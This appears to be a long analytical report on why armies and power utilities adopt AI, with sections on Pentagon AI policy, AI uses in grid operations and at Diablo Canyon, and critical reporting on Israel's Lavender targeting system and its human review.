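According to Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, a military that wants to keep up with its rivals can adopt a major innovation only if it has the money to buy or build it and an organisation able to change how it recruits, trains and operates. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz uses these two requirements to explain how new ways of fighting spread and affect the balance of power.

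The aircraft carrier shows why the second requirement matters. The British navy invented it in 1918 but was devoted to battleships, and at first used carriers mainly to launch planes that spotted targets for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and made better use of carriers, turning them into mobile airfields. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed.

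Cost also affects how long a lead lasts. An expensive technology with only military uses, such as stealth aircraft, spreads slowly, so the first army to get it keeps its advantage longer. Commercial technology usually spreads faster. Horowitz therefore considers two futures for military AI. If armies can adapt civilian software, the first to do so will gain little because others will soon catch up. If the most useful systems need secret military research or very expensive computing, the leaders could stay ahead for longer.

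Much of the Pentagon's current effort relies on commercial models, which suggests that any lead over rivals may not last long. AI ideas cross borders within months, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point, so the advantage goes to countries with the computing power, skilled staff and organisation to use them quickly and widely. That is a reason to adopt AI quickly, but not necessarily to cut testing, which is only one of the things that slow adoption.

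The theory also suggests that armies will more readily adopt tools that fit existing jobs than tools that threaten powerful groups. Horowitz gives Maven as an easy case, because sorting drone video doesn't reduce anyone's status. By contrast, the US military declined to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off and land on an aircraft carrier by itself. Horowitz attributes that decision to bureaucratic resistance.

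The Pentagon has plenty of money but struggles with organisation. Kane and Chaudhry report that a security clearance can take most of a year, and that certifying a system as secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon also often lacks the right to train AI on data from its own operations, because its contracts with suppliers didn't secure that right. The Barrier Removal Board can waive some rules, but it can't provide engineers or usable data.

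Officials disagree about whether the Pentagon is well organised to adopt AI. In August 2025 it moved its chief AI office down a level, so the office no longer reports directly to the deputy defence secretary. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, said the move signalled to the force that AI "isn't a priority". Supporters argued that it would bring research and use closer together. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) records both views and suggests that Congress could order an independent study.

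*Engines of power* offers another reason to doubt that fielding AI a few weeks sooner matters much. It treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that contributes to many military innovations but spreads slowly. Militaries connected to a strong industry in the technology benefit most. On this view, a state could field every new model within 30 days and still fall behind a rival with a stronger industrial base.

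### Companies and political sponsors

AI companies also help decide what armies ask for. In 2025 Army secretary Daniel Driscoll brought about 20 technology and industry executives to the Pentagon, where officials asked how their companies would solve military problems. The exercise led to Project ARIA, an Army programme to speed up its use of AI. About 11 of the companies are now deeply involved in it, according to Federal News Network's *Army’s Project ARIA seeks to accelerate AI adoption across the force* (2026). Companies that may later sell the solutions therefore helped shape the programme at an early stage, although the Army chose the problems, so this doesn't prove that suppliers invented a need.

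Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to military commands, is open about its commercial interest. In *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, published in War on the Rocks, it urged Congress to refill the accounts that pay for software like its own. It also noted that investors in defence technology companies expect returns, and that most of these companies depend on government contracts to provide them.

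The same article contains evidence that the AI race isn't always the first priority for funding. The war with Iran had drained the accounts that pay for most command software. In June the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency funds, including $21 billion to replace munitions, but nothing specifically for the AI software that its own directives required. Parts of the administration's 2027 modernisation plan also assumed roughly $350 billion in defence money from a further budget bill. Senior Republicans in charge of spending have responded coolly to that idea.

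AI companies sometimes press for limits on military use of their models, and Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract after insisting on them. Hegseth's memo requires new AI contracts to allow "any lawful use", which favours suppliers willing to accept that term.

Political sponsors can put AI ahead of other priorities. Hegseth announced the Pentagon's AI strategy in January and appeared the same day with Elon Musk at Musk's SpaceX. He also said that Pentagon networks would give staff access to Grok, made by another Musk company. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) notes that this was the Pentagon's third such strategy in four years, and that the Biden administration's version also called for rapid adoption of commercial models. The push for speed therefore predates Hegseth, but he added deadlines and a board that can waive rules. The new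 strategy also leaves out any mention of ethical use.

Hours before a planned signing ceremony, President Trump called off an executive order that would have placed new restraints on AI, over concerns that it could weaken the American lead. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, according to AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). Fear of losing that lead affected the decision, or was at least the public reason for it.

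Pressure from above can also make AI look more useful than it is. Under Hegseth's memo, future funding depends mainly on how much people use AI systems and how much those systems help their missions. But the Pentagon has also made GenAI.mil mandatory, according to Collins (2026) in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*. One official told Vincent that staff may not bring in any work they haven't run through AI at least once. The official wanted them to learn a new skill, which is a reasonable aim, but usage figures gathered under such orders are poor evidence of whether the tool is any good.

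### The cost of waiting

Some reasons to adopt AI quickly don't depend on sponsors or salesmen. Horowitz argues that critics should ask who did a job before AI and how well they did it. Someone who watches a screen for missile launches gets tired and makes mistakes. If software makes fewer mistakes, delaying it keeps the worse method in use. When an enemy is already using drones to attack soldiers, a delay in fielding a defence can lead to more deaths.

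The game leaves out the harm from delay unless the payoff for testing includes it. Suppose waiting lowers that payoff by 0.5, through lost lives and missed warnings, whatever the rival does. The payoff for testing would then be 2.5 or 0.5, depending on the rival's choice, and fielding early would be the better choice whenever c was below 1.5, instead of 1.

Horowitz thinks the US military more often adopts AI too slowly than too quickly. But the call to "hit the accelerator" is for faster spread of AI uses that have proved effective. Showing that a system is effective requires testing, so the call gives little support to fielding untested systems.

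Better testing could also reduce the delay. Kane and Chaudhry argue that commanders field only what has passed a test they trust, so paying for more testers and equipment would speed adoption. But Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office by about half in 2025, and the department's responsible-AI office had filled only three of ten posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. With fewer testers, officials are less likely to discover that their estimate of c is wrong.

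The right amount of testing also depends on the task. During the Iran war, Air Force special operations troops used AI "bots" to produce lower-classification versions of top-secret intelligence within seconds, so that they could share it with drone operators. The 30-day target applies equally to this task, where a mistake might expose a source, and to choosing what to strike, where a mistake might kill a family.

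Some commanders are more cautious than Hegseth. Breaking Defense's *‘Have to be very careful’* (2026) reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, called for a "reality check" in May 2026. Bradley said that few if any systems in current use run "true AI" on the battlefield itself. He expects that to change, and said that AI already makes special forces more efficient. But he also said that a commander who orders lethal force must be confident that it will stay within the law of war, and that machines "can't be held accountable".

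Helen Toner, CSET's interim director, told AP that people underestimate how carefully the US military treats new technology. Commanders want to strike at scale but also to avoid killing civilians or their own troops. They may give more weight to an accident than a defence secretary does, because they would have to deal with it.

Bradley said existing trials and standards would remain critical as AI comes into use. The Barrier Removal Board can waive those standards where they are Pentagon rules rather than law.

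## Why do power grids and other essential services adopt AI?

Grid operators adopt AI mainly because their work is getting harder and experienced staff are difficult to find. They mostly use it to forecast, search or get advice, and people still control the equipment. Utilities also hope to save money, but many projects fail or pay back slowly. A utility's earnings from AI depend partly on how its regulator treats the spending.

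### Why grids are getting harder to run

Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment. Operators have long forecast demand from the weather and the time of day, but wind and solar power make supply uncertain too. Suppose a region expects demand of 60 gigawatts tomorrow afternoon and 25 gigawatts from wind and solar. Operators schedule other sources, such as gas plants and batteries, to provide the remaining 35. If wind and solar fall 10% short, those sources must supply another 2.5 gigawatts, which is more than the two reactors at California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant produce together.

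Electricity also comes from more places than it used to. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, manages about 1,250 generating units, and many smaller ones are behind customers' meters. Its list of possible AI uses includes detecting these small generators from dips in a substation's load when prices rise.

Data centres add electricity demand that depends on how much computing their users want rather than on the weather. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) explains this in a review for Idaho National Laboratory, a US government energy laboratory. The research firm BloombergNEF expects US data centres to need 106 gigawatts by 2035, about twice California's record peak demand. Some researchers doubt such projections, partly because developers file duplicate requests for power, according to SAN's *What a California nuclear plant extension says about the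 future of energy*. California's energy commission expects the state's electricity demand to rise by about 50% through 2045, after decades of little growth, the Los Angeles Times reports in *California planned a nuclear exit. Now it's reconsidering* (2026).

All this gives control-room operators more data and more alarms to handle. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, set up a working group on AI in grid operations in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Its reasons included data overload and the mental load on operators. Utilities are also short of staff. Tech Monitor reports that in a poll by Honeywell, which sells industrial automation, 53% of respondents said they used AI to address labour shortages and help train staff.

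Stewart and colleagues think planners now face a mix of choices that people can't process unaided. They also warn that relying on AI to cope could leave people not understanding the grid.

### What the software does

| Task | What AI produces | Usual role |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Expected demand, wind, sunshine or battery charge | Informs |
| Contingency analysis | A ranking of dangerous failures, or a quick estimate of power flows | Informs, mostly in research |
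| Maintenance | A list of equipment likely to fail | Recommends, and occasionally controls |
| Document search | Relevant passages and a summary | Informs |

**Forecasting** is the most established of these. ERCOT uses machine learning to predict how much charge Texas's batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. The forecasts update every hour and look two hours ahead in five-minute steps and up to a week ahead in hourly steps. The software averages predictions from seven models and uses a separate model for some extreme weather. Forecasts can affect the grid indirectly, because scheduling software may use them to choose which power stations run. An error can therefore affect the grid before anyone questions it.

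Ordinary software needs only minutes to run **contingency analysis**, the check in the earlier Seattle example, on 9,000 single failures. But storms do knock out two lines at once, and checking every pair of those 9,000 pieces of equipment would mean about 40 million cases. ERCOT says a related calculation, which looks for the best way to run the grid while allowing for failures, takes so long that staff have to limit what they study in real time.

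A neural network can learn from solved cases to estimate the answer to a new one much faster. It might rank the 40 million pairs so that ordinary software has to solve only the worst few thousand. The software would then miss any dangerous pair that the network ranked too low, because it would never solve that case. Stewart and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for choosing remedies, in which a neural network proposes an action and a physics-based calculation checks it, which would catch a bad proposal. ERCOT lists faster analysis only as a possible use.

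Planners run similar calculations when someone applies to connect a new power station. At the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, these studies take 18 to 27 months. The organisation is developing an AI tool with Hitachi and Nvidia. Before the first pilots, it said the tool could cut the time by up to 80%, to roughly four or five months.

**Maintenance** software looks for signs that equipment is wearing out. Entergy Louisiana uses data from smart meters to predict which transformers are close to failure, so crews can replace them first. According to a trade report that Stewart and colleagues cite, the system has prevented 536 outages and avoided more than 48,000 minutes without power, or about 90 minutes per outage.

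But nobody can confirm that a predicted outage would have happened. If a fifth of those predictions were false alarms, the number of outages prevented would be about 430. Entergy could measure the false-alarm rate by leaving some low-risk transformers in place after a warning and counting how many failed. The system also reportedly reroutes power automatically, so that part of it would control the grid rather than advise its operators. Some fire-detection systems near California power lines can also trigger a line shutdown.

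**Document search** helps staff who must read a lot quickly. Operators at CAISO, which runs most of California's grid, sift through reports on out-of-service equipment. CAISO is piloting an assistant called Genie that picks out the important terms, matches them to grid and weather data, and answers in ordinary language. Engineers at the utility Southern California Edison use a chatbot to search telecom manuals and help diagnose network faults. Stewart and colleagues want strict checks on such answers because a mistake in technical guidance could have serious consequences.

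Software that controls the grid in real time without human approval remains rare. In *AI In Grid Operations*, a summary from the analyst firm Verdantix, Aguirre and Skinner attribute this to security, regulation and operational risk. They expect AI to spread where it strengthens the operator's control.

### How many utilities use AI?

The most ambitious figure is a forecast from Gartner (2025), which sells technology research and advice. It predicted that 40% of power companies would put "AI-driven operators" in their control rooms by 2027. Gartner's announcement doesn't define the term, which could mean software that throws switches or a chatbot that human operators use. With 2027 weeks away, there is no agreed way to check whether the prediction has come true.

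Gartner surveyed technology chiefs, and 94% of those at power companies planned to spend more on AI in 2025. The average planned increase was 38.3%. The announcement doesn't give the number of respondents or the size of their budgets, so the increases could be small in dollar terms. A company spending $100,000 on AI would add only about $38,000.

Honeywell's poll covered 300 decision-makers and "influencers" in US energy and adjacent industries, so not all of them worked for utilities. While 85% said their organisations were using or piloting AI, only 12% called it critical to operations. The gap isn't surprising, since even one small trial counts as piloting. Respondents most often named cybersecurity as a valuable use (57%), ahead of predictive maintenance (52%). Most (81%) expected AI to become essential within five years, a finding that favours Honeywell because it sells AI.

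A third survey, by 451 Research, covers staff at utilities and oil and gas companies. About three-quarters of the utilities reported AI work in predictive maintenance and in demand forecasting, according to S&P Global (2026), which owns the research firm. Respondents also said that about a quarter of the AI projects funded in the past year were meant to operate without human intervention. This doesn't necessarily contradict Aguirre and Skinner, because the survey counts projects of every kind, including office work, and records their goals rather than their results. S&P Global doesn't give the sample size.

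Grid operators' accounts are more restrained. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the company that runs the largest US grid, describes AI as having enormous potential that will take time to realise. But Jeremy Renshaw of the utility-funded Electric Power Research Institute told Utility Dive that executives who doubted AI five years earlier were now using it in innovative projects.

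### Does it save money?

Respondents to the 451 Research survey expected only 43% of the past year's AI projects to pay for themselves within 12 months of launch. They had already ended 34% of these projects, compared with 26% across all industries. The 34% includes 9% that they shut down after putting them into use. Another 37% were running and, in the respondents' judgement, delivering value.

A year is a short time in an industry that buys equipment to last for decades, so slow payback doesn't prove that a project was a mistake. Forty percent of respondents also said their projects had exceeded expectations for efficiency and productivity, though people who run a project have reasons to rate it favorably.

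*Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), an Idaho National Laboratory guide that helps utilities decide whether they are ready for AI, states that 95% of organisations report little or no measurable return on AI. The figure covers many industries, not utilities in particular, and a company that didn't measure its costs before adopting AI can't report a measurable return. The workbook attributes the low returns mostly to a poor match between what a business needs and what it is able to do, rather than to the technology.

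The largest labour saving that Stewart and colleagues mention is in customer service. At Octopus Energy, a British supplier, a chatbot handles 44% of customer inquiries, reportedly doing the work of 250 people. Stewart and colleagues cite a software vendor's web page for this. Even if the claim is right, answering billing questions is very different work from running a grid.

Utilities still plan to keep investing in AI. Stewart and colleagues report that smaller ones will adopt it despite the risks because they fear missing out on savings. Aguirre and Skinner warn of "AI Darwinism", in which utilities that are slow to adopt AI fall behind their peers, though analyst firms have an incentive to give such warnings because worried clients buy more research. Some organisations also get AI without separately deciding to buy it. In the 451 Research survey, 46% of organisations had got AI through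 an upgrade or add-on to software they already used, and 45% had got it built into hardware.

### How customers pay for it

Most American utilities that deliver power to homes have a local monopoly, so a regulator limits what they can charge. For a company with shareholders, the usual formula is:

allowed revenue = running costs + depreciation + taxes + (rate of return × value of assets)

The company earns a return on assets such as power lines and computers, but it recovers its running costs without profit. Suppose a utility spends $10 million on servers and software that will last five years. It recovers $2 million a year through depreciation, so the unrecovered amount at the start of each year is $10 million, $8 million, $6 million, $4 million and $2 million. If shareholders put up half the money and the regulator allows them a 10% annual return on their half of the unrecovered amount,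 they earn $1.5 million over the five years. If the utility rents the same software for $2 million a year, customers cover the rent and shareholders earn nothing.

Buying leaves the shareholders less than $1.5 million better off, because they could have invested their money elsewhere. If they would have accepted an 8% return, the gain is only $300,000. In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that a regulated firm has reason to use too much capital when its allowed return exceeds what investors require.

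This favours AI that comes with hardware and discourages AI that makes new hardware unnecessary. If shareholders finance half of a new $100 million power line at a 10% return, they earn $5 million in the first year. They earn nothing from software that adds the same capacity to existing lines for $1 million a year, though it would be far cheaper for customers.

Utilities still have some motive to cut running costs under the formula, because regulators typically reset prices only every few years. If a tool costs $300,000 a year and saves $1 million a year in labour, the utility keeps the $700,000 difference until the next review, when the regulator can pass it on to customers. A tool that prevents blackouts may not help the utility's accounts in the same way, since most of the benefit goes to customers.

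Regulators can reduce utilities' bias towards capital spending. Some US states let utilities earn a return on cloud computing contracts. Britain's regulator sets in advance what share of a network company's spending counts as an asset, largely regardless of what the company buys.

The capital bias can't explain why many organisations adopt AI, because they have no shareholders to reward. ERCOT and CAISO are non-profit, and Dairyland Power Cooperative belongs to the local cooperatives it supplies. Dairyland built a private language-model service called VoltWrite and now offers it to other rural cooperatives. Rate rules could plausibly affect AI adoption by utilities that do have shareholders, but the effect is unmeasured because the published results of the three surveys don't cover how companies expected to recover the cost.

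### What holds adoption back

Automating control-room work saves fewer staff than the drop in workload suggests, because someone has to be on duty day and night. North American rules also require the people who run the high-voltage grid to be certified. Covering one desk for all 168 hours of the week takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and training. Software that halves the work at that desk doesn't reduce the number of people needed if the desk must stay open.

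Utilities must also meet mandatory reliability and security standards. ERCOT says that the security rules limit its use of cloud computing, which other industries rely on for machine learning, and that buying its own supercomputers would be expensive. Much of its data is incomplete or scattered across separate systems. It has traditionally hired people for their knowledge of power systems, so few of its staff are ready to build machine-learning tools. ERCOT also says adoption is slow partly because the models are hard to explain.

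Fear of a rare disaster is harder to deal with. Suppose software that switches lines by itself would save $1 million a year but would also have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $2 billion blackout. The expected loss is $2 million a year, twice the saving. Yet a ten-year trial would have a 99% chance of passing without such a blackout, so the utility would learn very little from a clean record.

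If a dispatcher must approve each action and catches nine out of ten dangerous recommendations, the expected loss from the same software falls to $200,000 and it appears worth buying. The case for buying it therefore depends on whether dispatchers catch that many. Government guidance on AI in operational technology, published in December 2025, also relies on human oversight.

Stewart and colleagues say that suppliers are racing to add AI to their products, and that early adopters will also have to deal with poor installations and models that are still changing. A cautious utility can wait for others to find the faults.

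### Document search at Diablo Canyon

Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) agreed in 2016 to close Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear plant, by 2025. Some staff left. In 2022 the state decided to keep the plant open until 2030, so the remaining staff had to prepare applications to regulators on tight deadlines. Maureen Zawalick, a PG&E executive, has said these pressures led her to consider AI.

Zawalick estimated that staff spent about 15,000 hours a year searching databases, records and procedures. In early 2024 she met the founder of Atomic Canyon, a local start-up. Its employees then followed plant workers for a few weeks to see where they lost time. PG&E announced the purchase that November. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI* calls Diablo Canyon the first US nuclear plant to use generative AI, but the laboratory helped Atomic Canyon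 train its models.

Atomic Canyon built the models from about 53 million pages of public documents from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The software turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with a worker's question, and then finds passages whose numbers are close to the question's. A search for a diesel generator that won't start can therefore find a report that says "EDG failure". The software also writes short summaries. It runs on eight Nvidia processors at the plant, with no connection to the cloud, so that internal documents stay on site.

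The tool only provides information. Zawalick called it a "copilot" and said it was not a "decision-maker", according to The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025). Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's founder, argued that the risk is low because workers can return to the old search methods if the AI finds nothing. This fallback works when a search plainly fails, but a worker who gets four relevant reports and doesn't know that a fifth exists has no reason to look further.

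Utility Dive reported that the companies promised "significant cost savings". At 2,000 working hours a year, 15,000 hours is the work of seven or eight people. If the tool halved the search time and an hour cost $100 (an illustrative figure), PG&E would save $750,000 a year before paying for the software. Zawalick's estimate provides a baseline, which many AI projects lack, but PG&E has not published how much time the tool has saved.

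The plant's independent safety committee first heard of the deal from the press. After two visits, it called the use of AI positive and had no safety concerns. Electricity customers mostly fund the committee through a charge on their bills, according to a document from the CPUC, the state utility regulator. Dawn Addis, who represents the area in the state assembly, still had questions about safety and jobs. Tamara Kneese of the non-profit Data & Society accepted that document search could be useful but doubted that the plant would limit its use of AI to that.

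The technology has since spread. In August 2026 Atomic Canyon launched NIVA, an assistant it developed with industry bodies for the whole US nuclear fleet. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) reports that Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors, took part in a six-month pilot and cited knowledge transfer as one of its reasons. By October, operators of most of the country's 94 reactors had accepted the chance to use AI in their operations, according to an IEEE Spectrum passage quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026).

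A troubleshooting assistant is next. It would suggest what is wrong with equipment rather than just find documents, which partly bears out Kneese's prediction, though it still wouldn't control a reactor. Demand for such tools may also grow. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) notes that power companies want more output from existing plants and hope to reopen closed ones. PG&E has warned that extending Diablo Canyon's life a few years at a time makes it harder to keep qualified staff, according to the American Nuclear Society (2026), which is campaigning to keep the plant open until 2045.

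### How utilities' incentives differ from armies'

Utilities and armies both buy AI because they collect more information than their staff can examine. Armies can use the time they save to find and strike more targets. A grid operator can't increase demand at will, but faster analysis might let it run lines closer to their limits.

Rivalry matters much less to utilities than to militaries. A utility with a local monopoly doesn't lose customers when a neighboring utility has better software, so it gains little from being first. As in the earlier game between two states, such a small gain justifies fielding AI early only when the expected damage from accidents is also small. Unlike rival armies, utilities can also share what they learn, as nuclear operators do through NIVA and rural cooperatives do through VoltWrite.

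Hegseth's deadlines push Pentagon staff to move quickly, whereas utility managers answer to regulators who can fine the company for breaking reliability rules and bar it from charging customers for wasteful spending.

National rivalry affects the grid indirectly. Stewart and colleagues describe the use of AI on the grid as part of a race between the United States and China, and argue that winning it requires enough electricity for data centres. Utilities may therefore buy AI to cope with the demand the race creates.

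## Do organisations adopt AI because they distrust human judgement?

Before they adopted AI, some military leaders complained about people's limits, mainly that people work too slowly. There is much less evidence that armies or utilities adopt AI because they distrust their staff's judgement. In experiments, people followed a machine's advice about as readily as a person's.

### Three complaints about people

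Advocates of AI complain that people are slow, make mistakes and are swayed by emotion. Each complaint calls for a different kind of system. An army that finds its analysts accurate but slow needs software that reaches the same conclusions faster, and it can check the software against their work. If it thinks they make too many mistakes, it may want software that overrules them. If it fears they will act in anger, it may want a fixed standard that nobody can change during a war.

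The complaint about speed is clearest in *The Human-Machine Team*, which an Israeli officer published in 2021 under the pen name Brigadier General Y.S. In December 2024 The Washington Post identified the officer as Yossi Sariel, who wrote the book during a sabbatical at the US National Defense University. Sariel took command of Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals-intelligence unit, in February 2021.

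Abraham reported in *'Lavender'*, an investigation published by the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine in April 2024, that Sariel called people a "bottleneck" both in finding targets and in approving them. Sariel argued that an army can't produce enough targets in a day, however many people it assigns to the work. Sharma (2024) adds in *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas* that Sariel wanted to connect an "intelligence factory", which creates targets, to a "fire factory", which attacks them with suitable weapons.

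None of this means that analysts choose the wrong targets. Sariel wanted more targets and left the decision to attack with people. But faster software makes slow approval more noticeable. If officers can approve ten targets a day and software proposes 100, 90 wait, and the officers look like the problem even if they never make a mistake.

Complaints about human mistakes are common in the power industry. In the forecast mentioned earlier, Gartner presents "AI-driven operators" in control rooms as a way to reduce the risk of human error. But a forecast doesn't show why any particular utility bought a system. In Honeywell's poll, respondents mentioned labour shortages, cybersecurity and maintenance.

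The complaint about emotion comes from one of Abraham's sources, a senior officer identified only as B. He had used Lavender, the Israeli military's software for finding suspected militants, in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. B. said everyone there had lost people that day, and that he had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism than a soldier who lost a friend". He added that the machine's coldness made the work easier.

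People under stress sometimes reject a machine's output when it is right. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output. People also sometimes trust a machine that is wrong. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which faults in the Patriot missile system's automated identification contributed to three deaths.

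B. was explaining why he was comfortable using Lavender. He said this after the system was in use, so his remark is weak evidence of why the army built it.

### How Lavender scored people

Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. They said that Lavender scored almost all of Gaza's about 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.

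The software learned from data which traits known militants shared, then searched for those traits in everyone else. The Washington Post reports that a person's score could rise if they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed address or phone number, or appeared in Hamas files. These traits can suggest that someone is a militant but don't prove it, because people bombed out of their homes also move and change phones, and a militant's cousin may be in a family group chat with him.

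A score becomes a list of targets only when someone chooses a threshold. B. said Lavender marked 37,000 people as potential targets at its peak, but the number changed with how the army defined a Hamas operative. When the army used a broader definition, the system also picked out police officers and civil defence workers. Another source said the training data had included civil defence workers and employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, which would train the software to treat civilians' habits as signs of militancy.

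Once people were marked, a program called "Where's Daddy?" tracked them and alerted officers when they entered their family homes. Another system, the Gospel, recommended buildings rather than people. A man could therefore go from being scored to having his house hit by an air strike with little new work by an analyst.

### What the officers said about errors and review times

According to Abraham, the army at first used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found that 90% were correctly linked to Hamas. The army then approved its large-scale use. If the same error rate applied to all 37,000 people, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700.

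But an accuracy figure applies only to the threshold at which staff measured it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of the 20,000 people with the highest scores are marked in error, and 40% of the next 17,000. Lowering the threshold to include both groups would raise the number of errors from 2,000 to 8,800, or about 24% of the full list. B. said the army did attack at a lower threshold on days when it ran short of targets, and he described constant pressure from above to produce more.

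The strictness of the check also depended on how it defined Hamas. If the staff who reviewed the sample counted civil defence workers as operatives, they would have scored the software as correct when it marked one.

B. said that for suspected junior militants, officers eventually checked only that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. He spent about 20 seconds on each person and felt he added nothing except a "stamp of approval". Checking the target's sex would catch a woman using a marked man's phone, but not the error B. called the most common, in which a militant had given his phone to his son, his brother or another man.

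Officers still had to consider the expected harm to civilians before a strike. But two sources said the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant during the first weeks. Another officer defended the brief checks, saying a junior militant wasn't worth the staff time, and accepted that the army would sometimes attack the wrong person.

Abraham's sources are anonymous, and Fortune (2024) said it could not verify their account. But some of their claims have support elsewhere. In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's data science centre described a system that rated people by their similarity to known militants. He said his team ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people made the final decisions.

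### What the Israeli military denied

The Israeli military, the IDF, told the Guardian that it doesn't use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed militants it could attack. It said analysts must examine each target independently, and commanders must weigh the expected military gain against the harm to civilians. The IDF also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

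The first denial is hard to reconcile with the lecture, unless the lecturer was describing a different system. The other denials are easier to reconcile with Abraham's report, because the IDF described what its directives required, while the officers described what they did. Elliott (2024) reads the two accounts this way in *Expedient or Reckless* and notes that the IDF did not explicitly deny the 20-second reviews.

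Elliott supports the claim of haste with the air force's figures, which show strikes on 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty for targeting at any time and doubts that they could have reviewed so many targets properly. On his numbers, each lawyer would have had about 17 minutes per target, which is short for a decision to bomb a building but much longer than 20 seconds.

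Those 100 hours also ended well before the army approved the wide use of Lavender, according to Abraham. They show that the army was in a hurry, but not that it relied on Lavender. In a reply to the article, Cox, a former military lawyer, objected that a lawyer need not review every target and that reports based on unnamed sources deserve more caution.

### Did the software fail, or did commanders set the bar too low?

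Kahn and colleagues later wrote in a footnote that early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. On this view, the problem was the confidence threshold people chose rather than officers trusting the machine too readily.

They cite The Washington Post's investigation, which supports only part of this. The Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. They said that vetting a target from Lavender or the Gospel could take from three minutes to five hours, which suggests that 20 seconds was not the general rule. But they also said that the army had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and reduced this to one at the start of the war. Some soldiers skipped confirmation, and at times the only requirement was that the target was male,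 which matches what B. told Abraham.

The two explanations can both be true. Commanders can lower the threshold, which puts more doubtful names on the list, and shorten the check that might remove them. David Omand, a former head of the British surveillance agency GCHQ, told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, the fault lay in the rules people had set, not in a malfunction of the machines. Omand also pointed out that Israel had given no outsiders access to its system, so he couldn't have tested that claim.

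Experts interviewed for +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* also put the responsibility on people. But the data can be at fault as well as the rules. Human Rights Watch (2024) criticised Lavender and three other Israeli tools for relying on faulty data and inexact approximations. Raising the score threshold would not protect, for example, a man who scored 95 because he was carrying his brother's phone.

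The threshold also weakens the argument that a machine removes emotion from targeting. Lavender had no emotions, but the people who set its threshold were at war and under pressure. An angry commander who lowers the threshold can add thousands of people to the list at once, whereas an angry soldier can misjudge one target at a time.

### Did Israel adopt AI because it distrusted its analysts?

Sariel's book is unusually good evidence of motive because he wrote it before he took command and could act on its ideas. But the effort had begun without him. Unit 8200 had been experimenting with data science for more than seven years by then, and the Post dates Lavender to 2020. Aviv Kohavi, the army's chief of staff, already favoured AI when he appointed Sariel that summer.

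Kohavi also praised AI mainly for its output. He said analysts could once produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year, while the Gospel produced 100 a day. The comparison shows that the army's leaders valued output. It doesn't show that the software did 730 times as much work, because it may compare finished work with recommendations that analysts still had to vet.

The IDF gives accuracy as a reason too. It told the Post that its tools had made the human-led process more accurate and reduced harm to civilians. In June, the IDF (2024) said that it develops such tools to make its operations more precise and effective. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF who supports military AI, told the Post that AI was a "game-changer" for pace but not for quality.

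One would expect an organisation that adopts AI because its people make mistakes to compare the software's accuracy with theirs. The hand check of Lavender's selections measured the software's errors, but Abraham doesn't report a similar test of analysts working without it. Unit 8200 did audit one of its language-processing tools and found it less accurate than a human officer, according to two of the Post's sources. That result gave the unit some reason to trust people more than the tool.

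The unit reorganised as if it trusted human analysts less. Sariel had predicted that technology could replace 80% of the intelligence analysts who specialise in foreign languages within five years. Under him and other leaders, the unit cut its Arabic specialists and removed several commanders it considered resistant to AI. By October 2023, 60% of its staff worked in engineering and technology, twice the share a decade earlier.

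Two former senior commanders told the Post that this emphasis was a major reason Israel failed to foresee the Hamas attack. An experienced analyst had found Hamas's plans for breaking through the border but couldn't get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time. Former commanders may want to blame their successors, and officers can ignore a subordinate whether or not their unit uses AI. Still, the reorganisation is the strongest sign of distrust in the Israeli case, because it left fewer people who could challenge the machine's output with their own judgement.

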